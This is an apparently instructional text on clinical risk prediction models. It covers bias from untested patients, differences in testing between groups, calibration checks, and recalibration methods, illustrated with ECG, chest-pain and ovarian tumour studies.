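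Nobody at the clinic knows about the 40 cases among the unscanned patients. If the developer trains a model only on the scanned patients, it will predict a 30% risk for everyone with this record, because the records don't show how ill anyone looked. The clinic would then scan the other 800, although their real risk of 5% is below the threshold. If the developer instead counts the unscanned patients as healthy, the model will predict 6%, from 60 known cases in 1,000 patients. That is also below the threshold, so a doctor who followed the model would scan nobody, not even the patients who look ill and have a 30% risk.

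Many developers count untested patients as healthy, especially in models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), as Chang, Sjoding and Wiens explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022). One reason is that a model trained only on tested patients may be of little use for other patients. But if doctors used to overlook a certain kind of patient, the untested sick patients among them will be counted as healthy. The model will then predict low risks for that group, and doctors who follow it will go on overlooking them. Checking the model against the same records won't expose the problem, because a prediction of low risk for a sick patient who was never tested will be counted as correct.

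### How the ranking can come out backwards

In the table, training on the scanned patients gave everyone too high a risk. It can also rank patients in the wrong order, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Their example is unstable angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood but has not yet suffered detectable damage. A patient with this condition can have a normal ECG.

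Imagine 1,000 patients with a normal ECG and 1,000 with an abnormal one, and suppose that 100 in each group have unstable angina. Doctors catheterize 90% of the patients with angina, whose symptoms are worrying. They also catheterize 90% of the other patients with an abnormal ECG, but only 5% of the others with a normal one:

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Catheterized, with unstable angina | 90 | 90 |
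| Catheterized, without it | 45 | 810 |
| Share with angina among the catheterized | 67% | 10% |
| Share with angina among the rest | 1.2% | 10% |

The ECG contains no information about angina here, since 10% of each group have it. But doctors catheterized someone with a normal ECG only when something else worried them, so a model trained on the catheterized patients would learn that a normal ECG is a strong sign of angina. Among the patients who weren't catheterized, those with a normal ECG have the lower risk.

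The rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

odds of disease among tested patients = odds among all similar patients × (chance of a test with the disease / chance of a test without it)

For the patients with a normal ECG, this is 1/9 × 0.90/0.05 = 2, or two patients with angina for every one without.

Schubert and colleagues found the same reversal in real records from an emergency department. They trained three ECG models on patients who had a catheterization, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUROC was 74% to 77%. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits that led to neither a catheterization nor a stress test, and compared the scores with major heart problems and deaths in the next 30 days. The AUROC fell to between 38% and 48%, below the 50% expected from random ranking.

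Predicting a different outcome helped. The researchers trained more models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and tried them on the same untested patients. One model predicted heart attacks in which an artery is completely or almost completely blocked. These often show on an ECG, and the model had an AUROC of 71%. A model that predicted unstable angina had an AUROC of 31%. A model that combined all these conditions scored 52%, because it had learned both the real signs and the misleading ones.

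A heart problem or death within 30 days is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. These events followed 12.7% of the untested visits, which seems too many for missed heart attacks alone to explain. Some of these patients were probably too frail for a catheterization or seriously ill in other ways. Even so, the first three models also generally gave lower scores to patients who went on to die, and no emergency department would want to use such a score to decide whom to test.

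### Judging doctors' decisions without the missing results

Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried to learn which emergency patients doctors should have tested for a heart attack, without knowing what the missing tests would have shown. Their data covered 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass surgery, and the researchers counted those patients' tests as positive.

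The researchers used three-quarters of the patients to build a model that predicts a positive test from 16,405 pieces of information, all available when the patient reached the triage desk. They then applied it to the remaining quarter to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged. They checked for misjudgments by looking at what later happened to those patients, and did not assume that the model was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor.

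Overtesting was easier to detect than undertesting, because tested patients have results. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1.1% of tests were positive, and testing cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved. In the highest fifth, 42.9% were positive and the cost was $46,017. Because the cost varied so much with risk, 62% of the tests could cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved even though the average was $89,714.

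The model also predicted high risk for many patients whom doctors had not tested. If those predictions were right, testing them would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible and looked for what the model was missing.

#### What the doctor knew

The model had not used ECGs, which doctors had for 29.4% of visits and which influenced their decisions about testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Appendix* (2021) compares patients with the same predicted risk. Those whose ECG showed ST elevation, a typical sign of a heart attack, were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested, and their tests were 25 points more likely to be positive. When the researchers added the ECG recordings to the model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG and for every untested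 patient in the highest-risk group.

New information would normally raise some predictions and lower others, but here it lowered nearly all of them. This happened because the original model had learned from patients whom doctors tested partly for their bad-looking ECGs, and it then predicted similar risks for patients whose ECGs had reassured the doctor.

The 97.5% may overstate the ECG's role. According to the appendix, the second model also learned from the later health of untested patients, and its inputs included whether the patient had been tested. Either change could have lowered the predictions. But doctors can also consider more than the ECG, including how a patient looks and describes the pain, and much of that never reaches the records. If a vendor claims that a model would find thousands of missed cases, a hospital should ask whether anyone confirmed those cases or whether the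 vendor just added up predicted risks for untested patients.

#### What happened to untested patients

The researchers followed the untested patients for 30 days and counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late and confirmed with a blood test. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test for groups in which more than 2% of patients have such an event. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing them all. But the rate was 8.3% among the 0.9% with the highest predicted risks.

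Doctors seem not to have thought of a heart attack in some of the high-risk patients they left untested. These patients had not even had an ECG, which doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble, however frail. Of the highest-risk untested patients without an ECG, 4.3% had an event within 30 days. Doctors might have recognized the danger and decided that the high-risk untested patients were too frail for a stent, but the researchers had already excluded the most obviously unsuitable patients. The remaining high-risk untested patients were 58.5 years old on average, close to the 57.8 of tested patients.

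#### Comparing shifts

These results show that doctors left some high-risk patients untested, but they don't show that testing would have helped those patients. A trial that tested some of them at random could show whether testing helps. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead used a natural experiment. Some triage teams' patients are more likely to be tested, and patients don't choose which team is on duty. For each patient, the researchers used the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift to measure how readily that shift tested, and they adjusted for hour, day and season.

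Across all patients, arriving on a shift with more testing made no clear difference to health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, mortality over the next year was 2.5 percentage points (about a third) lower for those who arrived on the shifts with the most testing than for those who arrived on the shifts with the least.

The estimated benefit is surprisingly large. The true effect is probably smaller, which the estimate's wide margin of error allows. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on the quarter of shifts with the most testing, compared with 5.8% on the quarter with the least. If the mortality figure reflects that gap, about every 11 extra tests prevented one death. Fewer than half of the tests in this risk group are positive, so treatment would have to save at least one in five of the patients who got it. The researchers assume that a stent reduces the harm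 of a blockage by 25%, so it could save one in five only if most untreated patients died within the year.

Another explanation is that teams that test more are also more careful in other ways. Patients on high- and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, so the teams that tested more were not seeing different kinds of patients. The researchers also argue that better care in general would have helped low-risk patients too, and they found no such benefit. That is a fair point, but careful nursing may help the sickest patients most.

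The same comparison shows a risk in trying to save money by telling doctors to test less. On low-testing shifts, testing fell about as sharply for high-risk patients as for low-risk ones. In a cautious simulation of better choices, the total number of tests fell by 47%, but 29% of the remaining tests were for patients whom doctors had not tested.

#### How far to trust the study

The main results come from one teaching hospital, and the data are more than ten years old. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, the researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits across the US by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They classed 52.6% of the tests as overtesting. The number of undertested patients was at least 17.9% of the number tested. Insurance claims contain no ECGs, blood results or shift times, so the researchers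 could neither confirm diagnoses nor repeat the natural experiment. The Medicare data therefore support the overtesting finding well, but the undertesting finding less strongly.

If a test counts as positive only when a stent or bypass follows, a blockage treated only with drugs counts as a negative, and an unnecessary stent counts as a success. The cost estimates also depend on the assumed benefit of a stent. The researchers tried values from 20% to 30%, and testing the lowest-risk patients still cost more than $1 million per year of life gained.

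Follow-up was incomplete as well. Another large hospital stands two blocks away, and a heart attack treated there would not appear in the data unless the patient died. This would make undertesting look rarer than it was. The researchers estimated that the extra tests high-risk patients needed amounted to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number already done. The study provides good evidence that undertesting exists, but a hospital can't use it to plan how many more tests to do.

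### Groups that doctors test less often

Missing test results do more damage when some groups of patients are missing more of them than others. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens call differences in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship." A difference may be harmless if the less-tested group is healthier, but it is undertesting if doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk.

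Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 80% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of who is ill. The records will contain 80 cases in A and 40 in B. A model that counts untested patients as healthy and can distinguish the groups will predict a risk of 8% for A and 4% for B, although the true risk in both is 10%. At the invented clinic's threshold of 6.6%, the model will suggest a scan for everyone in A and nobody in B. The next set of records will contain even fewer cases in B.

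Leaving race or sex out of the model won't necessarily help, because other information, such as an address or past use of healthcare, can still reveal a patient's group. If nothing in the records distinguished the groups, the model would predict 6% for everyone and be equally wrong about both.

Chang and colleagues worked out when such neglect makes a model rank patients less well in one group than in another. In their simulations, the gap grew when doctors missed cases in the higher-risk group, but the two groups' AUROCs stayed within about one percentage point of each other when the missed cases were in the lower-risk group. Similar AUROCs don't show that the risk estimates are accurate, since a model can rank the patients within group B perfectly while estimating all their risks at half the true values. A gap can also appear when the same disease looks different in two groups. If doctors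 look for the heart attack symptoms typical of men, the women they miss may include some at very high risk, and the model will learn the wrong signs for women.

Differences in testing rates between groups can shrink when similar patients are compared. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at hospitals in Boston and Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Among patients matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the rates for White and Black patients were 63.0% and 61.3% for blood counts, 10.3% and 9.5% for blood cultures, and 17.2% and 19.3% for troponin tests. The results in Michigan were similar.

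A model that counts the untested as healthy could therefore understate Black patients' risk of serious infection and overstate their risk of heart damage, compared with White patients. The study can't show that either group was undertested, because two patients with the same complaint and triage score may still differ in risk. It also covers cheap, routine tests, and the gaps could differ for an MRI or a catheterization. At the hospital Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, women had slightly more heart tests than their predicted risk justified and Hispanic patients slightly fewer. A hospital should measure its own testing rates before judging which patients it undertests.

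The under-tested group may be defined by medical history rather than demographics. In the kidney disease data analysed in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of being tested. The study estimated that an ordinary model underestimated disease in both groups, with 55% more disease than predicted in people without diabetes and 13% more in people with it.

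### Statistical corrections

Researchers have several ways to correct for missing results. Each one replaces the missing data with an assumption:

| Correction | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | A tested patient counts for more if doctors rarely test people like her | The records contain everything that affects both testing and disease, and every kind of patient has some chance of a test |
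| Filling in | A model estimates the risk of untested patients, then trains again using those estimates | The same, and a patient's group affects testing but not disease once the model has the other information |
| Modelling the hidden disease | A model estimates how the disease develops between tests | The researchers have described the disease and doctors' testing habits correctly |
| Comparing doctors or shifts | Patients of those who test more show what others miss | Patients reach each doctor or shift more or less by chance |
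| Expert review | Specialists judge what the missing result would have been | Specialists can tell from the records |
| Giving a range | The analysis reports the highest and lowest plausible values | Very little, but the range may be too wide to use |

The simplest method is weighting. If doctors test one in ten patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind counts ten times. But when decision-makers use information that the records lack, the data can support only a range of answers, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). Schubert and colleagues tried weighting in a simulation of their angina problem. The ranking still reversed when the weights were based only on the model's input. Including the information hidden from the model in the weights prevented the reversal, but a real hospital wouldn't have that information.

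Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a way of filling in the missing results:

1. Train a model on the tested patients and use it to estimate the risk of everyone else.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of having a test.
3. Retrain the first model on all patients, lowering the estimate for an untested patient more if doctors usually test people like her. The lack of a diagnosis means little in someone whom doctors would rarely have tested anyway.
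4. Update the estimates and retrain until they stop changing.

In a simulation where doctors tested a quarter of patients and paid more attention to the lower-risk group, this method had a median AUROC of 78.7%, compared with 65.7% for counting the untested as healthy. Training only on the tested patients did slightly better, with a median of 81.5%, but was less dependable: its worst result was 62.3%, compared with 76.8% for this method.

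The simulation satisfied the method's main assumption, that doctors know nothing about a patient's risk beyond what is in the data. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, the ECGs showed that this assumption was false for heart attacks. The method also can't learn anything about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

Comparing doctors or shifts is the only correction in the table that allows for doctors acting on private information without relying on guesses or ranges. It still provides no information about patients whom even the doctors most inclined to test would not test. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgment for neurological patients whose natural recovery nobody could observe because of decisions about their treatment. A hospital could ask cardiologists to review untested patients in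 the same way, though the cardiologists might miss the same things as the doctors who decided against a test.

A model may also be used on patients who differ from those in its training records. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) finds that when this problem and missing results occur together, correcting for only one can give a misleading estimate of the model's performance. With real intensive care records, the study could only compare the methods' estimates with one another, because tests that were never ordered have no results. The surest remedy is to test some patients at random, as in an audit sample after launch.

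### A checklist for developers and buyers

- Choose an outcome that the model's inputs can reveal. An ECG model should predict blocked arteries or a weak heart, and a model for unstable angina also needs symptoms and blood results. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, suggests asking what data one would collect "if money were no object", which helps to show how far the available outcome falls short.
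- Find out how the developer treated untested patients. If they count as healthy, compare testing rates between groups of similar patients before trusting any low prediction. Predicting doctors' orders avoids the missing results, but such a model copies the doctors' neglect.
- Follow up the untested for long enough to catch a missed diagnosis. Deaths should come from a national or state register, and later diagnoses from other hospitals or insurers as well as the hospital's own records. Analyse patients separately if their doctors already knew of the disease and chose not to test.
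- Report accuracy for untested patients on its own. A good AUROC among tested patients can hide a reversed ranking in everyone else.
- Use only information that will exist at the moment the tool runs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer stopped at the triage desk, partly because doctors sometimes finish their notes days or weeks later, when they know the test result.
- Remove inputs that give away the doctor's suspicion. At that hospital, every patient tested for a heart attack had an ECG, compared with 27.5% of the others, so the mere existence of an ECG would tell a model a good deal about what the doctor thought. The same goes for troponin orders and requests for a cardiologist. A tool that runs only on patients who already have an ECG can use the recording, but its results then apply only to them.
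- List the kinds of patients whom doctors almost never tested. For these patients, the tool should show no prediction until someone has collected results.

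## Checking and correcting the predicted risks

Poor calibration may do little harm when a hospital only ranks patients, but a hospital with a decision threshold acts on the numbers themselves. At the invented clinic, the average gain from scanning a patient is $18,200 × the true risk − $1,200, which is zero at the 6.6% threshold. A wrong prediction can lead to either of two losses:

- A patient's true risk is 4%, but the model shows 8%, so the clinic scans her. The average gain is $18,200 × 0.04 − $1,200 = −$472, a loss of $472.
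- Another patient's true risk is 10%, but the model shows 5%, so the clinic doesn't scan him. It forgoes $18,200 × 0.10 − $1,200 = $620 on average.

A wrong prediction costs nothing if it still puts the patient on the correct side of the threshold. If it changes the decision, the cost depends on how far the true risk is from the threshold, not on the size of the error. Scanning a patient whose true risk is 6% loses only $108, even if the model predicted 20%. However, she may still worry about the 20%, and her doctor will misjudge what a positive scan means.

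*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example of a model with slightly better discrimination that would have led to worse decisions. Researchers compared two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham model, on 2 million UK patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 77.1% for QRISK2 and 77.6% for Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

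Developers still report discrimination far more often than calibration. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviewed 130 clinical tools that were in use or publicly available. Developers reported the AUROC or the ROC curve for 96 of them, and measures such as sensitivity and specificity for 66. Calibration plots were among the less common checks, although 71 of the tools show the user a probability.

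### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply the checks to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in more recent guidance titled *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They used data from 894 women who had surgery after the model was developed, 434 of whom had cancer.

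**Mean calibration** means that the average predicted risk equals the share of patients with the disease. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of cases divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk overall. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so the predicted risks added up to only about 353 cancers.

The calibration intercept measures the same fault on the scale of log odds, where the log odds of a risk *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It is the amount that must be added to every patient's log odds for the predicted number of cases to match the actual number. ADNEX's intercept was 0.81, so the correction multiplies each patient's odds by e^0.81, or 2.25. A prediction of 5% would become about 11%, which is above the 10% threshold that doctors commonly use to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery.

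**Weak calibration** also requires the predictions to have the right spread. To check this, a statistician fits the equation:

log odds of disease = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is *b*, and its ideal value is 1. (The calibration intercept comes from a separate fit with *b* fixed at 1.) A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, being too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. This is typical of overfitted models, which have learned chance patterns in their training data. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of its predictions was about right.

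**Moderate calibration** requires predicted and observed risks to match at every level of risk, not just on average. A calibration curve tests this by plotting the observed share of patients with the disease against the predicted risk. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above the diagonal line that marks perfect agreement, so the model understated risk at nearly every level.

**Strong calibration** requires the prediction to be right for every combination of the model's inputs. No real model achieves this.

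The 2024 guidance examines 32 performance measures and recommends reporting the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the disease. It warns against 15 of the measures. Most of these are "improper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better on average than one with the correct probabilities.

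When the researchers corrected ADNEX's predictions, the calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal and sensitivity rose, but the percentage of women classified correctly fell. At a threshold of 10%, higher predictions catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms, and the percentage classified correctly treats a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad. A buyer who looked only at that percentage would have preferred the uncorrected model.

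### How one summary figure hides a fault at the threshold

Suppose the invented clinic's model again predicts risks of 1%, 4%, 10% and 30% for groups of 600, 200, 120 and 80 patients, but the real risks differ. The table compares four possible faults. The average error, which researchers call the expected calibration error, is the gap between predicted and observed risk, averaged over all 1,000 patients.

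| Fault | Real risks in the four groups | Observed-to-expected ratio | Slope | Average error (percentage points) | Cost per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real odds are half the predicted odds | 0.5%, 2.0%, 5.3%, 17.6% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 2.2 | $29,100 |
| Predictions are too extreme | 2.3%, 5.3%, 9.1%, 18.3% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.1 | None |
| Only the 4% prediction is wrong | 1%, 8%, 10%, 30% | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.8 | $51,200 |
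| Only the 30% prediction is wrong | 1%, 4%, 10%, 40% | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0.8 | None |

The most expensive fault has one of the two smallest average errors. It leads the clinic not to scan 200 patients whose real risk is 8%, at a cost of $256 each. The fault in the last row has the same average error and the same observed-to-expected ratio, but it changes no decisions because the clinic already scans everyone in the 30% group. The slopes wouldn't reliably distinguish the two faults either, because with 58 cases each slope has a margin of error of about ±0.2.

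A model's predicted risks can also be too high in one range and too low in another, so that the errors cancel in an average. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot, with its confidence intervals, as the main tool. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older method that gives a single p-value for the whole model. The p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error. It also depends on sample size, so the test can miss a serious error in a small study and detect a trivial one in a very large study.

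### The curve near the threshold

There are two ways to draw a calibration curve. The older way is to sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into perhaps ten equal groups and plot one point per group. This can put patients with very different predictions in the same group. If most of the clinic's patients have a predicted risk below 5%, the top tenth might contain everyone from 10% to 60%. The other way is to fit a smooth curve through the patients' results. This avoids grouping, but the curve's shape depends on how much smoothing the statistician chooses.

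Either curve can mislead when there are few patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows 100 calibration curves for a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will get worse in hospital. Each curve was drawn from 100 patients simulated as if the model were exactly right, but the curves still varied widely. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. The invented clinic, where 5% of patients have the disease, would need about 4,000 patients with known results to meet that minimum. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that even 200 of each can be too few for a precise estimate, and recommends simulating the planned study to see how many patients it needs.

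A clinic should ask this question about the part of the curve where it makes its decision. Suppose it has results for 200 patients with a predicted risk of 4%, and 16 of them had the disease. The observed risk is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%, so the clinic can't yet be sure that these patients' true risk is above the 6.6% threshold. It would need about 1,200 such patients, with the same 8% observed risk, for the whole interval to be above the threshold.

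Errors in predicted risk matter less when they are far from the threshold for ordering a test. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model that estimates the risk of bowel or stomach cancer in people with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated for predicted risks up to about 17%. Above that, it overstated risk. For example, a prediction of 30% corresponded to a real risk of around 20%. About 92% of patients had predictions below 17.5%, and the rest would have been in the highest-risk group anyway.

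The clinic should repeat these checks for separate groups of patients. Suppose the 120 patients whom its model puts at 10% are 60 women with a real risk of 15% and 60 men with a real risk of 5%. The prediction is right on average, but the clinic loses $290 on every man it scans. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) compared calibration by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type. It describes a positive intercept as a sign of overestimated risk, while Van Calster and colleagues say it indicates underestimated risk, so anyone reading a vendor's report should check the direction against the observed and expected numbers of cases.

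### Chest pain tables that overstated risk

For decades, doctors estimated the chance of a blocked heart artery from a table based on a 1979 model by Diamond and Forrester, which used only age, sex and type of chest pain. Typical angina has three features: it is a constricting discomfort, it comes on with exertion, and it goes away within minutes of resting or taking a nitrate. Doctors call the pain atypical if it has two of these features, and non-anginal if it has one or none.

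The ESC used an updated version of the model in its 2013 guidelines. In 2019, it replaced the model's probabilities with new ones based on 15,815 more recent patients. The new probabilities were about one-third of the old ones, according to *ESC 2019 guidelines for the diagnosis and management of chronic coronary syndromes* (Saraste and Knuuti, 2020).

Bing, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of European Society of Cardiology pre-test probabilities*, compared both tables with CT scans of 1,613 patients from SCOT-HEART, a British trial. These are some of the results:

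| Patient | 2013 table | 2019 table | Blocked artery on CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 40–49, typical angina | 69% | 22% | 30% (9 of 30) |
| Man aged 50–59, non-anginal pain | 34% | 11% | 12% (15 of 125) |
| Man aged 60–69, typical angina | 84% | 44% | 53% (77 of 146) |
| Woman aged 50–59, typical angina | 47% | 13% | 18% (12 of 66) |
| Woman aged 50–59, atypical angina | 20% | 6% | 12% (8 of 67) |
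| Woman aged 60–69, non-anginal pain | 17% | 6% | 9% (9 of 103) |

This is stronger evidence than most calibration studies provide, because the trial assigned patients to CT at random. In most other studies, doctors decided whom to scan.

The overestimates made many more people eligible for tests. The 2019 guidelines recommend testing when the probability is above 15%. By that standard, 25 of the 30 combinations of age, sex and symptoms in the 2013 table would qualify for testing, compared with 12 in the 2019 table. Saraste and Knuuti report that in PROMISE, a North American trial, half of the patients the old model had put at intermediate risk fell below 15% with the new probabilities.

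The old model overstated risk more in some settings than in others. *Clinical pre-test probability for obstructive coronary artery disease* tested it on 1,440 patients at 25 European centres. The old model, from 1979, gave them an average risk of 58.9% and a 2011 update gave 47.3%, but only 31.7% had the disease. The old model's overestimate was less than twofold here, perhaps because doctors had sent half of these patients for catheterization and so probably already suspected serious disease.

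By contrast, the 2019 table slightly underestimated risk. When Bing and colleagues divided their patients into ten groups by predicted risk, the observed share with disease was typically 2.3 percentage points above the prediction. The table gave 130 patients (8%) a probability between 5% and 15%, but more than 15% of similar patients had a blocked artery. Two-thirds of the 130 were women. The guidelines left testing in this range to the doctor's discretion, so some of these women may have missed a useful scan.

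#### The current version

In 2024, the ESC replaced the table with a model that adds five risk factors, such as smoking and diabetes, to age, sex and symptoms. *Great debate* reports that its AUROC is about 75%. The Dutch cardiology society endorsed the guidelines in July 2026, but *2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines* (Hirsch, Baur and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model never gives a risk above 45%, while the guidelines recommend going straight to catheterization above 85%. Doctors are supposed to raise the estimate for findings such as an abnormal ECG, but the guidelines don't specify by how much, so each doctor adjusts it differently and nobody can check the calibration of the adjusted estimates.

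The model may understate low risks outside the countries where researchers developed it. The ESC warned that results could vary by region. *Comparison of Risk Assessment Strategies* applied the model to 17,612 Chinese patients who had a CT scan for chest pain. The model put 8,159 of them at 5% risk or below, the group whose tests the guidelines recommend deferring. If those predictions were accurate, at most about 408 of these patients would have had a blocked artery, but about 767 (9.4%) did.

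According to the study, this is low enough for the approach to be safe. Over nearly six years, 3.9% of the low-risk group died or had a heart attack, the same as under the 2019 approach. But a 5% threshold is of little use if the patients below it have an average risk of 9.4%. Doctors had referred all of these patients for a scan, so they may have been sicker than others with the same predicted risk. A Chinese hospital should therefore check the model on its own patients before deferring tests based on a low prediction.

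### Models at new hospitals

The coronary tables became wrong over decades, but a model can be wrong from its first day at another hospital. Patients there may have the disease more or less often, or its laboratory may measure an input differently. Studies from 2026 illustrate several kinds of error, although none of them involves a model for ordering tests:

- *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* tested a score for patients whose heart had stopped outside hospital. The score predicts whether the heart will start beating again. In Chiayi City, Taiwan, the slope was 0.90, close to ideal, but the intercept was 0.71. The real odds were therefore about twice the predicted odds.
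- *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* reports an intercept of −0.335 and a slope of 0.83 for a model that predicts death from septic shock. It advises using the model only to rank patients until a hospital has recalibrated it locally.
- *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* tested a model that predicts whether treatment before surgery will eliminate a rectal tumour. The slope was 0.57, and the AUROC was 62%, compared with 78% in the original researchers' own test at another site.

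Small hospitals have more trouble calibrating predicted risks because they have data from fewer patients. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (2026) examines an academic hospital and two mostly rural satellite hospitals in Tennessee, and suggests that supplementing a small hospital's data can help.

### Four ways to repair the predictions

Before changing a model, a hospital should find out why its predictions are wrong. If a new blood analyser reads 10% too high, the hospital should correct the readings, because recalibrating the whole model would also change the predictions for patients tested on the old analyser. *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) adds that nobody has agreed on how local a "local" correction should be. It says patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris.

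Comparing how common a disease is at two hospitals doesn't show how to correct a model's predictions. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article describes a coronary disease model developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had blocked arteries. In Innsbruck, 44% did, but the model still overstated risk there (calibration intercept −1.04, slope 0.63) because the patients' characteristics led it to predict even more disease than they had.

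#### A new intercept

The simplest repair multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) describes a model of pain after surgery that predicted an average risk of 57.7% in a new group of patients, while 36.1% had pain. The researchers divided the observed odds by the predicted odds:

(0.361 / 0.639) / (0.577 / 0.423) = 0.414

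A patient with a predicted risk of 60% has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 0.414 gives 0.62, or a risk of 38%.

This shortcut is approximate because the odds of the average risk differ from the average of the patients' odds. In the first row of the table of faults, it gives a factor of 0.54 instead of the correct 0.50. Estimating the intercept by logistic regression avoids this problem.

A new intercept needs the least data because it changes only one number. With results for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, the invented clinic could estimate the factor to within about a third. A new intercept works when the model is wrong by a similar amount for everyone, as in Taiwan. It can't correct predictions that are too extreme, so *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes it as typically insufficient for models trained on small samples.

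#### An intercept and a slope

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, estimates both *a* and *b* in the equation above and uses them to convert each old prediction into a new one. In the rectal cancer study, this brought predictions into line with results. But the new predictions ranged only from about 12% to 31%, and the AUROC was still 62%. A clinic with a 6.6% threshold would treat every patient alike because all the new predictions are above it, so using the model wouldn't change its decisions.

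With the same 1,000 patients, the invented clinic's margin of error for the slope would be about ±0.23. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, a simulation study from August 2026, found that correcting both the intercept and the slope gave slopes that varied a lot from run to run. Correcting only the intercept gave steadier results, but they were consistently worse when the link between the inputs and the disease had changed. A hospital with few cases may therefore have to choose between a correction that is too simple and one it can't estimate well.

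#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can correct a curve of any shape, as long as the correction never reverses the order of two patients' predicted risks. It sorts patients by predicted risk and compares each group's observed risk with that of the next group. If the observed risk falls from one group to the next, the method merges the two groups.

Suppose that at the invented clinic, 14 of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 4% have the disease, as do 6 of the 120 with a predicted risk of 10%. The observed risks are 7% and 5%, the reverse of the predicted order, so the method gives all 320 patients the same risk of 20/320, or 6.25%. The clinic would then scan none of them, but with two more cases the shared risk would be 6.9% and the clinic would scan them all.

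This sensitivity to a few cases is the method's main weakness. The method needs enough cases in every part of the risk range, especially around the threshold, whereas logistic recalibration uses all the patients to estimate two numbers. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) advises against recalibrating at all if the shape of the error varies between samples of patients.

#### Refitting the model

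Refitting keeps the same inputs but re-estimates how much each one contributes. It is the right repair when an input relates differently to the disease at the new hospital. Only refitting can improve the ranking, because the other repairs either keep patients in the same order or give some of them equal risks. It also needs the most data. Refitting fixed the coronary model in Innsbruck, where researchers had 4,888 patients. In the rectal cancer study, with 348 patients and 73 complete responses, the refitted model was no better than the imported one.

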